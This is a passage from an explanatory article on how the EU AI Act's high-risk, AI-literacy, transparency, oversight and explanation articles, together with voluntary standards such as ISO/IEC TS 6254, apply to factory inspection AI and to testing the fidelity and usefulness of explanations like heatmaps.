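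Many of the systems that factories use to inspect products or improve settings will fall outside these articles, because the amended Act's definition of safety components excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control or performance optimisation. However, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a camera that inspects safety-critical parts could raise different legal questions from one that inspects chocolate. Even then, the system must meet the other conditions for high-risk classification to be considered high-risk.

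If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules generally apply only after a significant change to its design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A factory that replaces a model should therefore check its legal position as well as repeat the technical tests.

Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's risk class. The European Union softened this article in 2026, and companies don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training inspectors to search the rest of a board when a highlight looks wrong would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

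### Standards, and whether the rules ask for fidelity or usefulness

Companies that follow the Act's harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. The others were still in development, so manufacturers don't yet have a harmonised test for whether an explanation satisfies Articles 13 and 14.

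In the meantime, ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from two international standards organisations, offers voluntary guidance on meeting different stakeholders' explainability objectives over an AI system's life cycle. It also discusses which methods suit which objectives, which fits the practice of choosing explanations by role. But it is not one of the Act's harmonised standards, so a company that follows it gets no presumption of compliance.

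Articles 13 and 14 concern usefulness more than fidelity, since they address whether people can interpret and use the output properly. They imply some need for fidelity, because an explanation that misstates why the model produced its output could lead people to misinterpret it. But they set no fidelity test, and they don't require evidence that people decide better with the explanation than with the output alone.

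Article 86 serves a different purpose. A worker challenging an assessment needs a truthful account of how the company reached it, even though that account might not help anyone make a better decision. The article doesn't set a fidelity test either, and a company could describe the system's role correctly without computing any attributions.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 helps organisations choose explanation methods that suit their objectives, but it sets no common pass mark for fidelity or usefulness. NIST's voluntary principles cover accuracy and understanding, but not better decisions. A factory that wants proof of both fidelity and usefulness has to write the tests into its own acceptance criteria. For the circuit-board line, the criteria could require that the heatmap's pixel ranking beat a random ranking on a named set of boards, and that the heatmap reduce the combined cost of errors and time in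 the three-version trial.
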